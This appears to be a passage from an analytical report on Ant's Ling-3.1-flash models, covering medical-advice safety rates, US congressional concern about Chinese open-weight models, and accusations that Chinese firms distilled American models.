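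The study measured potential harm, which might not occur if a patient ignores bad advice or a doctor corrects it. The rates come from 100 chosen cases, while many of Afu's 20 million daily consultations are probably about minor problems, so the rates can't simply be multiplied by that number. But if even one of the best models gives potentially dangerous advice in almost one case in eleven, a hospital shouldn't let Ling-3.1-flash or LingSante-3.1-flash advise patients without a doctor's review. It is unconfirmed whether either model has been tested on NOHARM.

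Yesil points out that making the weights public doesn't satisfy the rules for clinical use. A hospital would still need to test the model on its own patients' cases and possibly get a regulator's approval.

### US policy on Chinese open models

Companies in the United States also face a political risk. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the chairs found that companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good.

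The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that replacing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American alternatives. The recommendations are not legally binding. Whether the report names Ant is unconfirmed, but a ban based on a model's country of origin would still cover Ling-3.1-flash. A company that hopes to win federal contracts should make sure it can switch models without rewriting its software.

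One concern is dependence. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which low prices and public weights bring in users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. Its main example is Alibaba's Qwen family, which had more than 100,000 derivative models on Hugging Face by March 2026. Ling's following is far smaller. The page for Ling-3.1-flash had only 86 likes at a time when it already described the model as open for download, so few American companies are likely to depend on it so far.

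### The distillation accusations

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and many developers use it to make small models from their own large ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of service.

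In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Reuters also reports that one US official described distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

No one has confirmed whether Ant is one of the other three companies. Ant is an affiliate of Alibaba, but it develops Ling separately from Alibaba's Qwen, so the accusation against Alibaba is not evidence about Ling-3.1-flash. Ant's use of distillation for LingSante-3.1-flash is not evidence either, because the teacher models may have been Ant's own. Ant could settle the question by naming those teachers and the models that generated the synthetic data for Ling-2.6.
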